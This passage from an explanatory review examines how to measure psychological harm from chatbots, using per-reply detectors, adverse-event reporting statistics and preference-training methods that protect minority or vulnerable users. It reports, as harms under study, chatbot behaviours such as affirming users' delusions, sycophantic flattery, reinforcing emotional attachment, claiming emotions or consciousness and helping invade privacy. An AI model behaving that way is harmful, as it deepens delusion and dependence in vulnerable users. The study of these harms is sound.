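An affectionate reply may be harmless to one user and bad for another, or harmless once and damaging after a month. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, conclude that a developer cannot recognise psychological harm in a single reply and should not try. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, propose to detect narrow behaviours by the chatbot in each reply and then add up the detections over a conversation. They chose eight:

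- claiming to be conscious
- claiming a human life history
- claiming a body or physical sensations
- claiming emotions
- reinforcing attachment, for example by asking the user to stay because the chatbot enjoys the company
- presenting itself as better than human relationships, or as a substitute for them
- promising to agree with the user whatever happens
- helping the user to invade someone else's privacy

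Each behaviour could plausibly lead to harm, is narrowly defined and has signs that can appear in a single reply. Akpinar and colleagues do not regard the list as complete, and it omits an important case. If a chatbot soberly agrees that the neighbours are spying on the user, its reply shows none of the eight behaviours, but Sharma and colleagues would count it as severe reality distortion.

Labelled examples of these behaviours are scarce, so the researchers generated their own. They wrote specifications of each behaviour, used them to produce test prompts, and collected replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For most of the behaviours, GPT-5.4.2 judged each reply three times and the majority verdict became the label. This produced 47,062 replies with 373,873 labels, of which 2.7% were positive. A human annotator checked 2,959 labels and agreed with 92.4%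 of them.

The best detector had two stages. A statistical classifier that needed little compute picked out suspicious replies, a language model checked those, and the detector flagged a behaviour only if both stages detected it. On held-out replies that a human had labelled, its precision (the share of its flags that were right) was 86% and its recall (the share of instances of the behaviour that it found) was 76%, averaged over the eight behaviours. The language model alone had 80% precision and 78% recall, and needed nearly four times as many calls. All the detectors did worst on claims of emotion.

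Results on real conversations were less clear. On excerpts from the companion app Replika, the language model alone flagged 27% of replies as claiming to have a body. Most of these contained role-play stage directions, which the researchers had left out of their training data. In a sample of 10,066 replies from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older OpenAI models, the two-stage detector flagged 1.5% and the language model alone flagged 0.4%. These two rates are hard to reconcile because the two-stage detector flags a reply only if the language model also flags it.

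To study how the behaviours accumulate, Akpinar and colleagues used DelusionEval, a collection of conversations in which people and chatbots showed behaviour linked to delusions. It contains 6,237 replies from 705 conversations, and the two-stage detector flagged 14.9% of the replies. The researchers measured persistence as a ratio, called lift:

lift = P(behaviour in the next reply, given that it is in this one) / P(behaviour in any reply)

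A lift of 1 means that a behaviour is equally likely whether or not the previous reply showed it. The lift was about 3.6 for claims of emotion and 7.3 for reinforcing attachment. If a chatbot reinforced attachment in 2% of all replies, a lift of 7.3 would mean that it also did so in about 15% of the replies that came right after one reinforcing attachment. Different behaviours also appeared together in the same reply between 3.6 and 15.3 times as often as expected by chance.

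This supports adding up detections over a conversation, but it does not show that conversations get worse as they go on. Suppose a chatbot claims emotions in a random 20% of its replies in one conversation out of ten, and never in the others. The overall rate is then 2% and the lift is 10, even though no conversation gets worse. Some of the overlap between behaviours also comes from their definitions, since expressing a personal desire may count as claiming both consciousness and emotions.

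Akpinar and colleagues do not say how many flags should worry a developer. Nobody yet knows which patterns predict harm, and the team names linking its measurements to users' actual outcomes as the most important next step. The method is still useful because it counts behaviour that developers can change, and it does not require them to guess a user's state of mind.

### Companies grading themselves

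A developer that measures harm in its own logs decides what counts as harm, how hard to look and what to publish. It can also find a problem and do little about it. In March 2025, OpenAI and a laboratory at MIT published troubling findings about heavy users of ChatGPT. The press investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* recounts that safety researchers then suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous, and OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The criticism of the study may have been fair, but OpenAI could have used its logs to run a larger one.

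Outsiders can check part of a company's work by creating conversations whose content they know. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that alerts parents to dangerous chats. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published that October, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after the accounts are linked, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media, the institute's parent organisation, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only on accounts with weeks of such conversations.

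The test provides a way to estimate, without reading any real user's messages, how much a detection system misses. It cannot show how many real users are affected. Nor does it show that OpenAI undercounts distressed users, since the company may count a conversation without considering it serious enough to tell a parent.

Defenders of log measurement can point out that OpenAI voluntarily published its October 2025 figures, which brought it unwelcome headlines. A separate organisation could also measure the harm. Szoke and colleagues cite the argument that a system cannot be its own safety monitor, and they designed their monitor to run outside the chatbot, although it relies on an OpenAI model. Any such monitor needs access to the conversations, so the objection becomes a question of who besides the developer should have that access.

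### The cost to privacy

People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. Cox (2026) revealed in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT prompts for OpenAI, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it has acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably didn't know that people were reading them.

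The contractors rate replies to improve ChatGPT, partly by making it less sycophantic, and do not count harms. But measuring harm also requires some human readers to check the classifiers and handle urgent cases. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team that reviews conversations in which users plan to hurt others and may refer cases to the police. At the time, OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Help may still come too late. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

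Clio reduces the need for human readers, and Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in its final summaries of 5,000 conversations. However, *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how an attacker could extract private information from summaries of this kind. Clio also protects privacy by hiding clusters below a minimum size, which can hide rare harms because they affect few people.

Akpinar and colleagues propose that detectors read only the chatbot's replies, and that they be tested on artificial or public conversations instead of sending users' chats to human reviewers. They also advise developers to encrypt the results, delete them when they are no longer needed and never use them to judge an individual. These measures help protect users' privacy, but a chatbot's reply often repeats what the user has confided. Anthropic checked its classifier for emotional conversations on chats that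 users had explicitly agreed to share. This is fairer to users, but the chats may not be typical.

How much a measurement intrudes on users' privacy depends on what the developer wants to know. Software can count incidents without keeping names or quotations. But to find out whether someone has become more dependent on a chatbot over three months, a developer has to link that person's conversations, which builds up an intimate history.

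### Harm after the conversation ends

If a user stops writing because they are in hospital, the log looks the same as if they had lost interest. Harm is also hard to detect from the messages themselves. In a study of emotional conversations, Anthropic compared users' first three messages with their last three and found that their language usually became slightly more positive. Anthropic calls the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, but says it cannot claim lasting emotional benefits. The study did not examine delusions, and a user whose delusion Claude had just confirmed might well sound happier. It also did not follow individual users over time, so it could not look for growing dependence.

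The case for measuring harm in logs is strong when the behaviour is plainly dangerous. If a new version confirms twice as many delusions as the old one, the developer should fix it without waiting to learn what happened to each user. The case is weaker for warmth, long sessions or frequent use, which may comfort one person and isolate another. A developer can count these precisely and still not know whether a higher number is worse. Because Clio analyses only conversations, Tamkin and colleagues recommend combining it with user surveys and studies of real-world effects.

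## The view that chatbots need adverse-event reports, as drugs do

When a user in crisis stops writing to a chatbot, its developer does not know why, but a parent, partner or doctor may. People who want an adverse-event system for chatbots would therefore invite anyone who sees a suspected harm to report it. They would collect the reports in one place and look for harms reported more often with one chatbot than with others.

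### From algorithmovigilance to a Yellow Card for chatbots

The idea began in healthcare. In 2021 the medical informatics researcher Peter Embi proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the harmful effects of medical algorithms. He modelled it on "pharmacovigilance", the term for drug-safety monitoring. Its meaning has since widened, and *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* uses it to cover complaints and user behaviour as well as technical performance.

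In 2024 Balendran and colleagues listed practices for putting the term into effect. They noted that a medical AI system's automatic logs record each step it executes but may contain little about the clinic where an error occurred. They therefore proposed letting patients, clinicians, operators and developers report an "adverse AI-system reaction". Each report would include the system's version, the events leading up to the error, and any other equipment or software that influenced the result.

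Psychiatrists and AI researchers have since extended the idea to consumer chatbots. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) borrow the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. They argue that something similar can happen between an agreeable chatbot and a user who welcomes agreement. The user states a suspicion, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a stronger version, which shapes the chatbot's next reply.

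To test this, the team ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Simulated users cannot show what happens in a human mind, and the team calls many aspects of its proposal speculative. But two team members have seen similar cases among patients with emerging psychosis or mania in British mental health clinics.

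Short scripted tests may miss harm that develops over a long exchange, because some real conversations last for days. Filters for openly dangerous statements may miss it too. Dohnány and colleagues conclude that new kinds of failure will keep appearing after release. They propose a central platform, modelled on the Yellow Card Scheme, where users and professionals such as teachers and therapists could report these failures.

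In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) add a division of labour. Clinicians see the patient but not how the model works, developers see the conversations but lack the clinical training to interpret them, and regulators have the power to act but no signal to act on. Clinicians would therefore identify cases and report them in a standard form, researchers and developers would use the reports to find and fix the cause, and regulators would check that the problem had been fixed. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest adapting the Yellow Card Scheme itself for this.

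They also suggest a way to find cases that nobody would otherwise report. Psychiatrists already ask patients with new psychosis about drug use. They could also ask which chatbots a patient uses, for how long and at what hours, whether the patient believes the chatbot is conscious, and what happens when the patient stops using it. In *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026) call for a public register that would take reports from relatives as well as users and health professionals.

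A reporting system has two advantages over a search of the logs. The first is that nobody has to define the harm beforehand, as they would for a classifier. A user's worried sister can describe what she saw. The emails to OpenAI's leaders in March 2025 were in effect spontaneous reports of this kind.

Reports can also cover what happened offline, such as a hospital admission, a lost job or a death. They can come from people who do not share the user's delusion, which matters if the user is delighted with the chatbot. But a relative who knows the outcome has often never seen the conversation.

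### Comparing shares of reports

Disproportionality analysis does not need a denominator, because it compares shares of reports instead of rates of harm. Suppose a developer has 500 reports about a new version of its chatbot, 12 of which describe reinforced delusions. It has 8,000 reports about its other versions, 40 of which describe the same thing. These invented figures fill a two-by-two table:

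| | Reinforced delusions | Everything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | a = 12 | b = 488 | 500 |
| Other versions | c = 40 | d = 7,960 | 8,000 |
| Total | 52 | 8,448 | N = 8,500 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the new version's share of delusion reports by the share for the other versions:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 2.4% / 0.5% = 4.8

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed this measure on the Yellow Card database. Their minimum criteria for a signal were three reports, a PRR of 2 and a chi-squared of 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from an even spread:

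χ² = N(ad − bc)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Chance alone produces a value above 4 about one time in twenty. In the invented case the value is about 28, so the new version meets all three criteria.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. It compares the number of delusion reports per other report:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = ad / bc = (12 × 7,960) / (488 × 40) = 4.9

The two ratios are close whenever the harm makes up a small part of all reports. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of muscle breakdown in reports to the US drug regulator, gives the standard 95% interval for the odds ratio:

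exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

Here the interval runs from 2.6 to 9.4. Almost all of its width comes from the two small counts, 12 and 40. Collecting thousands more reports about other problems would hardly narrow it.

### Why small counts need shrinkage

The ratio of actual to expected reports is unreliable when the counts are tiny. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) compares one report where 0.001 were expected with 100 reports where 0.1 were expected. Both are a thousand times the expected number, but a single report could be a clerical error.

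The expected count E is the number of delusion reports the new version would have if delusions made up the same share of its reports as of the whole database:

E = (a + b)(a + c) / N = (500 × 52) / 8,500 = 3.06

The information component (IC) compares the actual count with this number, on a scale where each extra unit means a doubling:

IC = log₂[(a + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)] = log₂(12.5 / 3.56) = 1.81

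An IC of 1.81 means there were about 3.5 times the expected number of reports. This ratio is lower than the PRR, mainly because the 12 reports also raise the expected count.

Adding 0.5 to both numbers is a form of shrinkage, which pulls unstable ratios towards 1. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2011), in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*, are a primary source for the method. It reduces the ratio for the single report from 1,000 to 3, but the ratio for the 100 reports only to about 168. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, a study of eye drops, gives the lower limit of the 95% interval:

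IC₀₂₅ = IC − 3.3 × (a + 0.5)^(−0.5) − 2 × (a + 0.5)^(−1.5)

For the new version this is 0.83. For the single report it is about −2.2, well below the usual threshold of zero.

Adding 0.5 applies the same amount of shrinkage to every database. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, describe a more flexible method, which DuMouchel published in 1999. It is called empirical Bayes because it learns from the data how much to shrink:

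1. The analyst calculates the actual and expected counts for every pair of product and event in the database.
2. The analyst assumes that the true ratios come from a mixture of two gamma distributions, which are flexible curves for positive numbers. One describes the many pairs with ratios near 1 and the other the few with much higher ratios. A computer finds the mixture that makes all the counts in the database most probable.
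3. For each pair, the analyst combines this mixture with the pair's own counts. The result is a range of plausible ratios, which the analyst summarises by a geometric mean (EBGM) and a lower 5% limit (EBGM05).

A simpler calculation with a single gamma distribution shows how much the estimate for the new version depends on the rest of the database. If the other ratios vary widely (shape and rate both 0.5), the estimate is (12 + 0.5) / (3.06 + 0.5), or 3.5. If they cluster tightly around 1 (shape and rate both 10), it is (12 + 10) / (3.06 + 10), or 1.7.

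Drug regulators can apply DuMouchel's method because their databases cover thousands of drugs and reactions. A developer with six chatbot versions and ten kinds of complaint would have little data to apply it to.

### Thresholds and false alarms

*Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists* sets out common thresholds for all four measures and counts a drug-event pair as a signal only if it meets every threshold.

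| Measure | Invented case | 95% interval | Common threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 4.8 | 2.5 to 9.1 | PRR at least 2, χ² at least 4, at least 3 reports |
| ROR | 4.9 | 2.6 to 9.4 | lower limit above 1, at least 3 reports |
| IC | 1.81 | 0.83 to 2.48 | lower limit above 0 |
| EBGM | needs the whole database | needs the whole database | lower 5% limit above 2 |

These thresholds are conventions. One study in the catalogue of the EMA, Europe's medicines regulator, required three reports and a lower limit above 1 for the PRR. The study of muscle breakdown required more than 100 reports, so the invented case would have failed. A stricter threshold saves staff time but delays the discovery of rare harms.

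Evans and colleagues tested their criteria on 15 newly marketed drugs with the highest levels of reporting in Britain. The method produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% were probably effects of the patient's underlying disease, and 17%, or about 80, needed further evaluation. Simple arithmetic picked out many known reactions, which is reassuring, but the test did not measure how many real reactions the method missed. Drugs with many reports are also the easiest to analyse.

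### What the invented case shows

If the 52 delusion reports were spread at random over all 8,500, the new version would have 12 or more of them less than once in 20,000 times. That calculation assumes that the reports are independent and that the developer made only one comparison. A developer that checks 20 kinds of harm in each of 10 versions makes 200 comparisons. About five of them would show an excess with a chi-squared above 4 by chance, although the other two criteria would remove some. Tan and colleagues warn that the PRR and ROR can produce too many false discoveries for this reason. Even with 200 comparisons, chance is unlikely to produce a chi-squared of 28.

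The result doesn't show that delusions have become more common. Suppose the new version would have drawn 2,400 reports, but the developer fixed a billing fault that would have caused 1,900 of them. Without the fix, the 12 delusion reports would have been 0.5% of the total, the same share as for the other versions, giving a PRR of 1. With the fix, they are 2.4% of the remaining 500, and the PRR rises to 4.8 although the number of delusion reports is the same.

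A chatbot developer can check for this by dividing the 12 reports by the number of conversations with the new version, and the 40 by the number with the other versions. The resulting rates measure reports, not harm. They also do not show that the chatbot caused the delusions, because people who were already becoming ill may have been more likely to choose the new version.

The reports give the developer a reason to read 12 conversations closely. If it finds a common pattern, it can build a classifier for that pattern and count it in the logs. The developer can therefore use reports to identify a harm that nobody had defined, and logs to measure how common the chatbot's part in it is.

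### What a chatbot report would need to record

A good drug report includes the product and batch, the dose, the dates of treatment and the reaction. Each item is harder to specify for a chatbot.

A useful report would identify the exact model version, because "ChatGPT" is too broad and even "GPT-4o" covered both the flattering update of April 2025 and the version before it. It would also include the system prompt and whether the chatbot remembered past conversations. Few users know these details, but a developer could attach them automatically if the report included a conversation identifier.

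Recording more detail also splits the reports into smaller groups. Three versions, four system prompts and two memory settings make 24 products, so the 12 delusion reports would average half a report per product. Recording everything in the reports but analysing them by version first would be more practical. Reporting also needs a rule for harms that develop across several versions. Drug analysts often count only the "primary suspect" drug in each report, and the closest equivalent may be the version in use when relatives first noticed a change.

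Chatbot use has no obvious unit of dose. A total message count is inadequate because exposure also depends on the subject, such as a spreadsheet or a divine mission. Developers could record the number of messages on the relevant subject, the longest session, the number of days of use and the hours of use at night. They would have to interpret these measures carefully, since someone entering a manic episode may sleep less and write more regardless of what the chatbot says.

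Drug regulators also rely on a shared dictionary, MedDRA, so that a reaction gets the same code even when two doctors describe it in different words. Chatbot harms have no agreed dictionary. Au Yeung and colleagues note that people use "AI psychosis" for mania without psychosis, emotional dependence and ordinary software errors. They want psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have experienced the problem to agree on a working definition.

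Even the term "reinforced delusions" in the invented case combines what happened to the user with what the chatbot did. It would be better to code these separately, because a relative may know only about the delusion and a developer only about the reply. The register should also keep the reporter's own words, because a harm nobody foresaw has no code, and disproportionality analysis cannot find it until someone reads the first few reports and creates one.

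Whether a product appears harmful can depend on what it is compared with. *Adverse event reporting patterns of rituximab and obinutuzumab in B-cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma* compares each drug only with other drugs in reports from patients with the same cancer, which avoids mistaking effects of the cancer for effects of the drug. Similarly, a companion app should be compared with other companion apps, and a general chatbot with others that people use for emotional support. One developer's files cannot provide that comparison, which is a good argument for a central register.

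Such a register would have to accept ordinary complaints and publish their totals. If it accepted only reports of delusions, they would make up 100% of every product's reports and the PRR would always be 1. Totals can be hard to get even for drugs. *Risk of Death and Adverse Effects in Patients on Liothyronine*, a review of a thyroid medicine, applies disproportionality analysis to US reports but not to Yellow Card data, because the total number of reactions to all drugs was not readily accessible.

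Duplicate reports are a serious problem when counts are small. Suppose the 12 reports came from four cases, each reported by a mother, a doctor and a journalist. Without the duplicates, the new version would have 4 delusion reports out of 492. The PRR would fall to 1.6 and the chi-squared to below 1, so the signal would disappear.

*Roles of myeloperoxidase and the AMPK/PI3K/AKT/eNOS pathway in osimertinib-induced cardiotoxicity* describes how analysts clean the US database by keeping only the latest record for each case number. This removes earlier versions of a report but not separate reports of the same case under different numbers. A conversation identifier would catch many of these duplicates, although a relative who reports a case may not have one, and a register would need strict rules about who could use the identifiers.

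### Under-reporting, publicity and masking

*Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025) notes that spontaneous reports capture only a fraction of adverse events. This need not distort a ratio. If users report one in a hundred problems of every kind for every version, all four counts in the table shrink by the same factor and the PRR stays the same.

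The PRR is misleading when people harmed by one version are less likely to report the harm than people harmed by another. A chatbot that is better at convincing users of false beliefs may draw fewer complaints about them, and a sufficiently persuasive one might produce no signal. If half of the new version's delusion reports had never been filed, its PRR would have been 2.4 instead of 4.8.

Routine questions from clinicians and reports from relatives would help. A developer could also check how many of the conversations in which its classifier had found a confirmed delusion had led to a report. If the proportion differed between versions, the developer would know not to trust a comparison of their reports.

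Publicity has the opposite effect, because news about a reaction prompts more people to report it. Drug-safety researchers call this notoriety bias. With chatbots, most of these reports are likely to concern the current version, since people have stopped using the older ones. A news story that tripled the number of delusion reports about the new version would inflate the PRR as much as the duplicates did.

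One check is to look at reports about other chatbots from the same weeks. If their delusion reports also rose, news coverage is a likely explanation. A better check is to count harms by the date of the conversation instead of the report, because a news story can change when people report a harm but can't add harmful conversations to the previous month's logs.

Masking occurs when one product has so many reports of a harm that other products look normal by comparison. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* lists a related problem, competition bias, among the weaknesses of both ratios. Suppose the developer adds a companion app to the comparison group, and the app has 1,000 reports, 300 of them about delusions. Delusions then make up 3.8% of reports in the comparison group, and the new version's PRR falls from 4.8 to 0.6, which makes it look safer than average.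 An analyst who notices the masking can easily correct it by repeating the analysis without the dominant product.

### The reports that already exist

There is no Yellow Card database for consumer chatbots. The scheme's website has a page for reporting problems with software, apps and AI, but general-purpose chatbots fall outside the rules for medical software because companies don't market them as medical products. The main public sources are databases of AI incidents, which researchers compile largely from news reports.

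Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tested two of these databases by asking how often US users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged the thoughts or behavior, or failed to discourage them. In the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, they found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025.

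This is nearly a tenfold increase in entries, but many of them repeated the same events or discussed the problem in general. After the researchers removed these, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

The AI Incident Database, which is separate from the OECD's, had 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2025 entries included reports of safety tests and an article about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. When the researchers estimated the number of harms behind each entry, the 2025 total was between 10,014 and 110,025, almost all of it from two general articles. Counts from such sources can depend more on how an entry is defined than on what happened to users.

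Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the trend without relying on incident counts. They combined OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users with data on the growth of chatbot use and OpenAI's test results for successive models. They estimated that relevant conversations tripled, from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, total harm grew, but the share of conversations with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%.

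This illustrates why exposure matters, but the numbers are weak. The researchers assumed that the share of users in distress stayed constant and that all chatbots behave like ChatGPT. The error rates come from OpenAI's tests on difficult cases, so the totals are probably much too high. The apparent improvement also depends on OpenAI's assessment of its own models. The researchers' uncertainty calculation gave a 59% weight to their conclusion that use was growing while harm per conversation fell, and 32% to the possibility that the data could not settle the question.

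A larger collection has similar limits. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. They took 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from a repository called AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The incidents range far beyond chatbots and include a school security system mistaking a bag of crisps for a gun.

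Sexualised depiction was the most common specific harm to individual children, with 316 incidents. There were 79 incidents of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. Jiao and colleagues caution that these figures count harms that appear in public reports and don't measure how often they happen to children. Journalists and courts notice sudden, visible events, so a child's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot may never be reported.

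The study also shows how much coding decisions matter. When a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot, the researchers coded the harm to him as "loss of life", under physical harms. Anyone who searched the psychological category for self-harm would miss the case. In a sample of 150 incidents, the two coders' agreement on harm categories was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. By the usual standard, firm conclusions require at least 0.80.

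These databases are useful for learning that a kind of harm exists and for studying individual cases. They are poorly suited to disproportionality analysis because news stories seldom identify the chatbot's version and the databases contain few ordinary complaints for comparison.

Searches of PubMed and arXiv for work from 2025 onwards found no disproportionality analysis of chatbot reports, so the method's value for chatbots is untested. Developers are in the best position to try it because they already receive complaints and could match each one to a model version. A fair test would apply the method to complaints from before April 2025 to see whether it would have flagged sycophancy before OpenAI's staff and the public noticed it.

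## The view that training and pre-release tests should change first

Logs and reports reveal a harm only after it has reached someone. If a new version of a chatbot harms 80,000 people a week, even monitoring that detects the problem within days will be too late for tens of thousands of them. Monitoring also doesn't change the training that may have produced the harm. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 people in the US who used chatbots for emotional support. They argue that companies should answer for how they design chatbots and what they reward, not just for individual replies or the handling of crises.

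People who hold this view want developers to train on an objective that doesn't let high average approval hide severe harms, and to test for harms to vulnerable users before release. Rare harms are much easier to find when testers focus on the users most at risk. Suppose a harm occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000 overall, but in 1 in 10 of those with a user in a manic state. A tester who samples ordinary conversations needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. A tester who can simulate manic users realistically has a 96% chance after 30 conversations.

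### How pooled comparisons lose the size of a harm

Suppose 100 users compare two answers. Answer A has a value of 1 for 99 of them and −1,000 for the other, while answer B has a value of 0 for everyone. A's average value is (99 − 1,000) / 100, or −9.01, so B is better on average. But if each user chooses the answer that is better for them, A wins 99% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry-Luce formula then puts A's score 4.6 above B's, and training favours A.

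More comparisons would not help. If the last user lost 2 instead of 1,000, A's average value would be 0.97 and A would be the better answer, but all 100 users would make the same choices as before. No algorithm given only those choices can distinguish the two cases. More generally, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that however many pooled comparisons a method uses, there is some population for which it ranks answers differently from their average benefit.

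They attribute the problem to hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the preference model's input, such as who the rater is. Their example is a chatbot for university applicants. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Training on these users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but may leave poorer students without the money they need.

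Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the preference model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others:

BC(a) = average over all answers b of P(a preferred to b)

This differs from majority rule. Suppose 60 users rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. Most users prefer X to Y, but X wins 60% of its comparisons with the other two answers and Y wins 70%, so Y gets the higher score. The rule helps the minority here only because Z was among the answers, and it takes no account of how badly X would have hurt anyone.

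In practice people don't always choose the better answer, and they are less consistent when the difference is small. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that many repeated comparisons by one person could therefore reveal how strongly that person feels. One comparison from each of many people cannot. They measure the resulting loss as "distortion", the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit that training achieves. If benefits lie between 0 and 1, the worst-case distortion of any method that gets one comparison per user is at least

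(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

where β measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. For β = 5 this is about 2.5, which means that a method can end up with only 40% of the achievable benefit. Standard preference training can do considerably worse.

Low distortion does not protect against rare harms. If the values in the invented case are rescaled so that the loss of 1,000 becomes 0 and the gain of 1 becomes 1, B has an average value of 0.999 and A has 0.990. Choosing A then has a distortion of only 1.01, close to the perfect value of 1.

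### Predicting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a preference model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, answer a has a mean score μ_a and a standard deviation σ_a, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ[(μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)]

A large σ suggests that people disagree about an answer for reasons the model's data doesn't record. The developer can then judge answers by a low quantile instead of the mean, such as the 1% quantile, the score that only 1% of the distribution falls below.

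The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the models which standard each rater had used. They then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A standard preference model scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the prompts. The best distributional model, when it scored each answer by its 1% quantile, did so for 13%, and was only slightly less accurate about helpfulness (66% compared with 68%).

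To detect a rare harm, a developer has to look at a quantile lower than the share of users harmed. Answer A is worse than B for 1% of users, so a developer that looks at A's 5% quantile will still prefer A. For a harm to 1 user in 10,000, the quantile would have to be below 0.01%, and an estimate that far into the tail depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. The comparisons still don't show whether the loss was 2 or 1,000.

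### Training for the worst-off group

In symbols, standard preference training maximises the average score minus the drift penalty:

max over π of E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the chatbot, π_ref is the starting model, r(x, y) is the preference model's score for answer y to prompt x, KL measures the drift and λ sets the size of the penalty. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give each group u its own preference model r_u and maximise the score of whichever group is worst off:

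max over π of min over u of E[r_u(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Each round of training finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the chatbot to raise that score. Developers seldom know the groups beforehand, so Chakraborty and colleagues infer them from raters' choices. They start with several preference models, assign each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, refit the models, and repeat.

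They tested the idea on two groups of raters simulated by GPT-4. With equal numbers in each group, a single preference model predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the other group was ten times as large, its accuracy fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. A chatbot trained for the worst-off group beat the starting model 60% of the time by the minority's standards, compared with 45% for one trained on the lopsided data, and it left the majority no worse off.

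Concentrating on one group can lower the average, however. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) therefore offers a compromise that minimises

(1 − χ) Σ_g μ_g L_g(π) + χ max over g of L_g(π)

where L_g is a measure of how badly the chatbot fits group g's preferences and μ_g is the group's weight. Setting χ to 0 gives the ordinary average, and setting it to 1 counts only the worst-served group.

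Later work supports the idea, but the evidence does not concern severe harms. *MixDPO* (2026) reports that averages hid a poorer fit for under-represented education groups in two human preference datasets. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) trained separate preference models for three inferred groups among 60 simulated raters, which reduced the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. But the raters disagreed only about length and style, and each group had 20 members, so the experiment is weak evidence about small minorities.

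*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) allows groups to overlap, since a user may be both a teenager and depressed. Its algorithm provides a guarantee that holds for every listed group at once. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, versus 1.28 for a method that ignored groups.

The guarantee requires a lot of data from a small group. With two possible answers and two groups (everyone and the rare group), the bound requires about 54,000 comparisons from the rare group to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the group doesn't prefer some other answer by more than 55% to 45%. If the group contains 1 user in 10,000 and the developer samples users at random, it would need about 540 million comparisons in total. This is a worst-case bound, so real data may require fewer. A developer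 could also recruit members of the group directly, if it knew who they were. Brodkey and colleagues' chatbot also needs information about each user's groups while it is in use. A developer may know a user's age, but detecting that someone has become manic this week is much harder.

### Training against the worst outcomes

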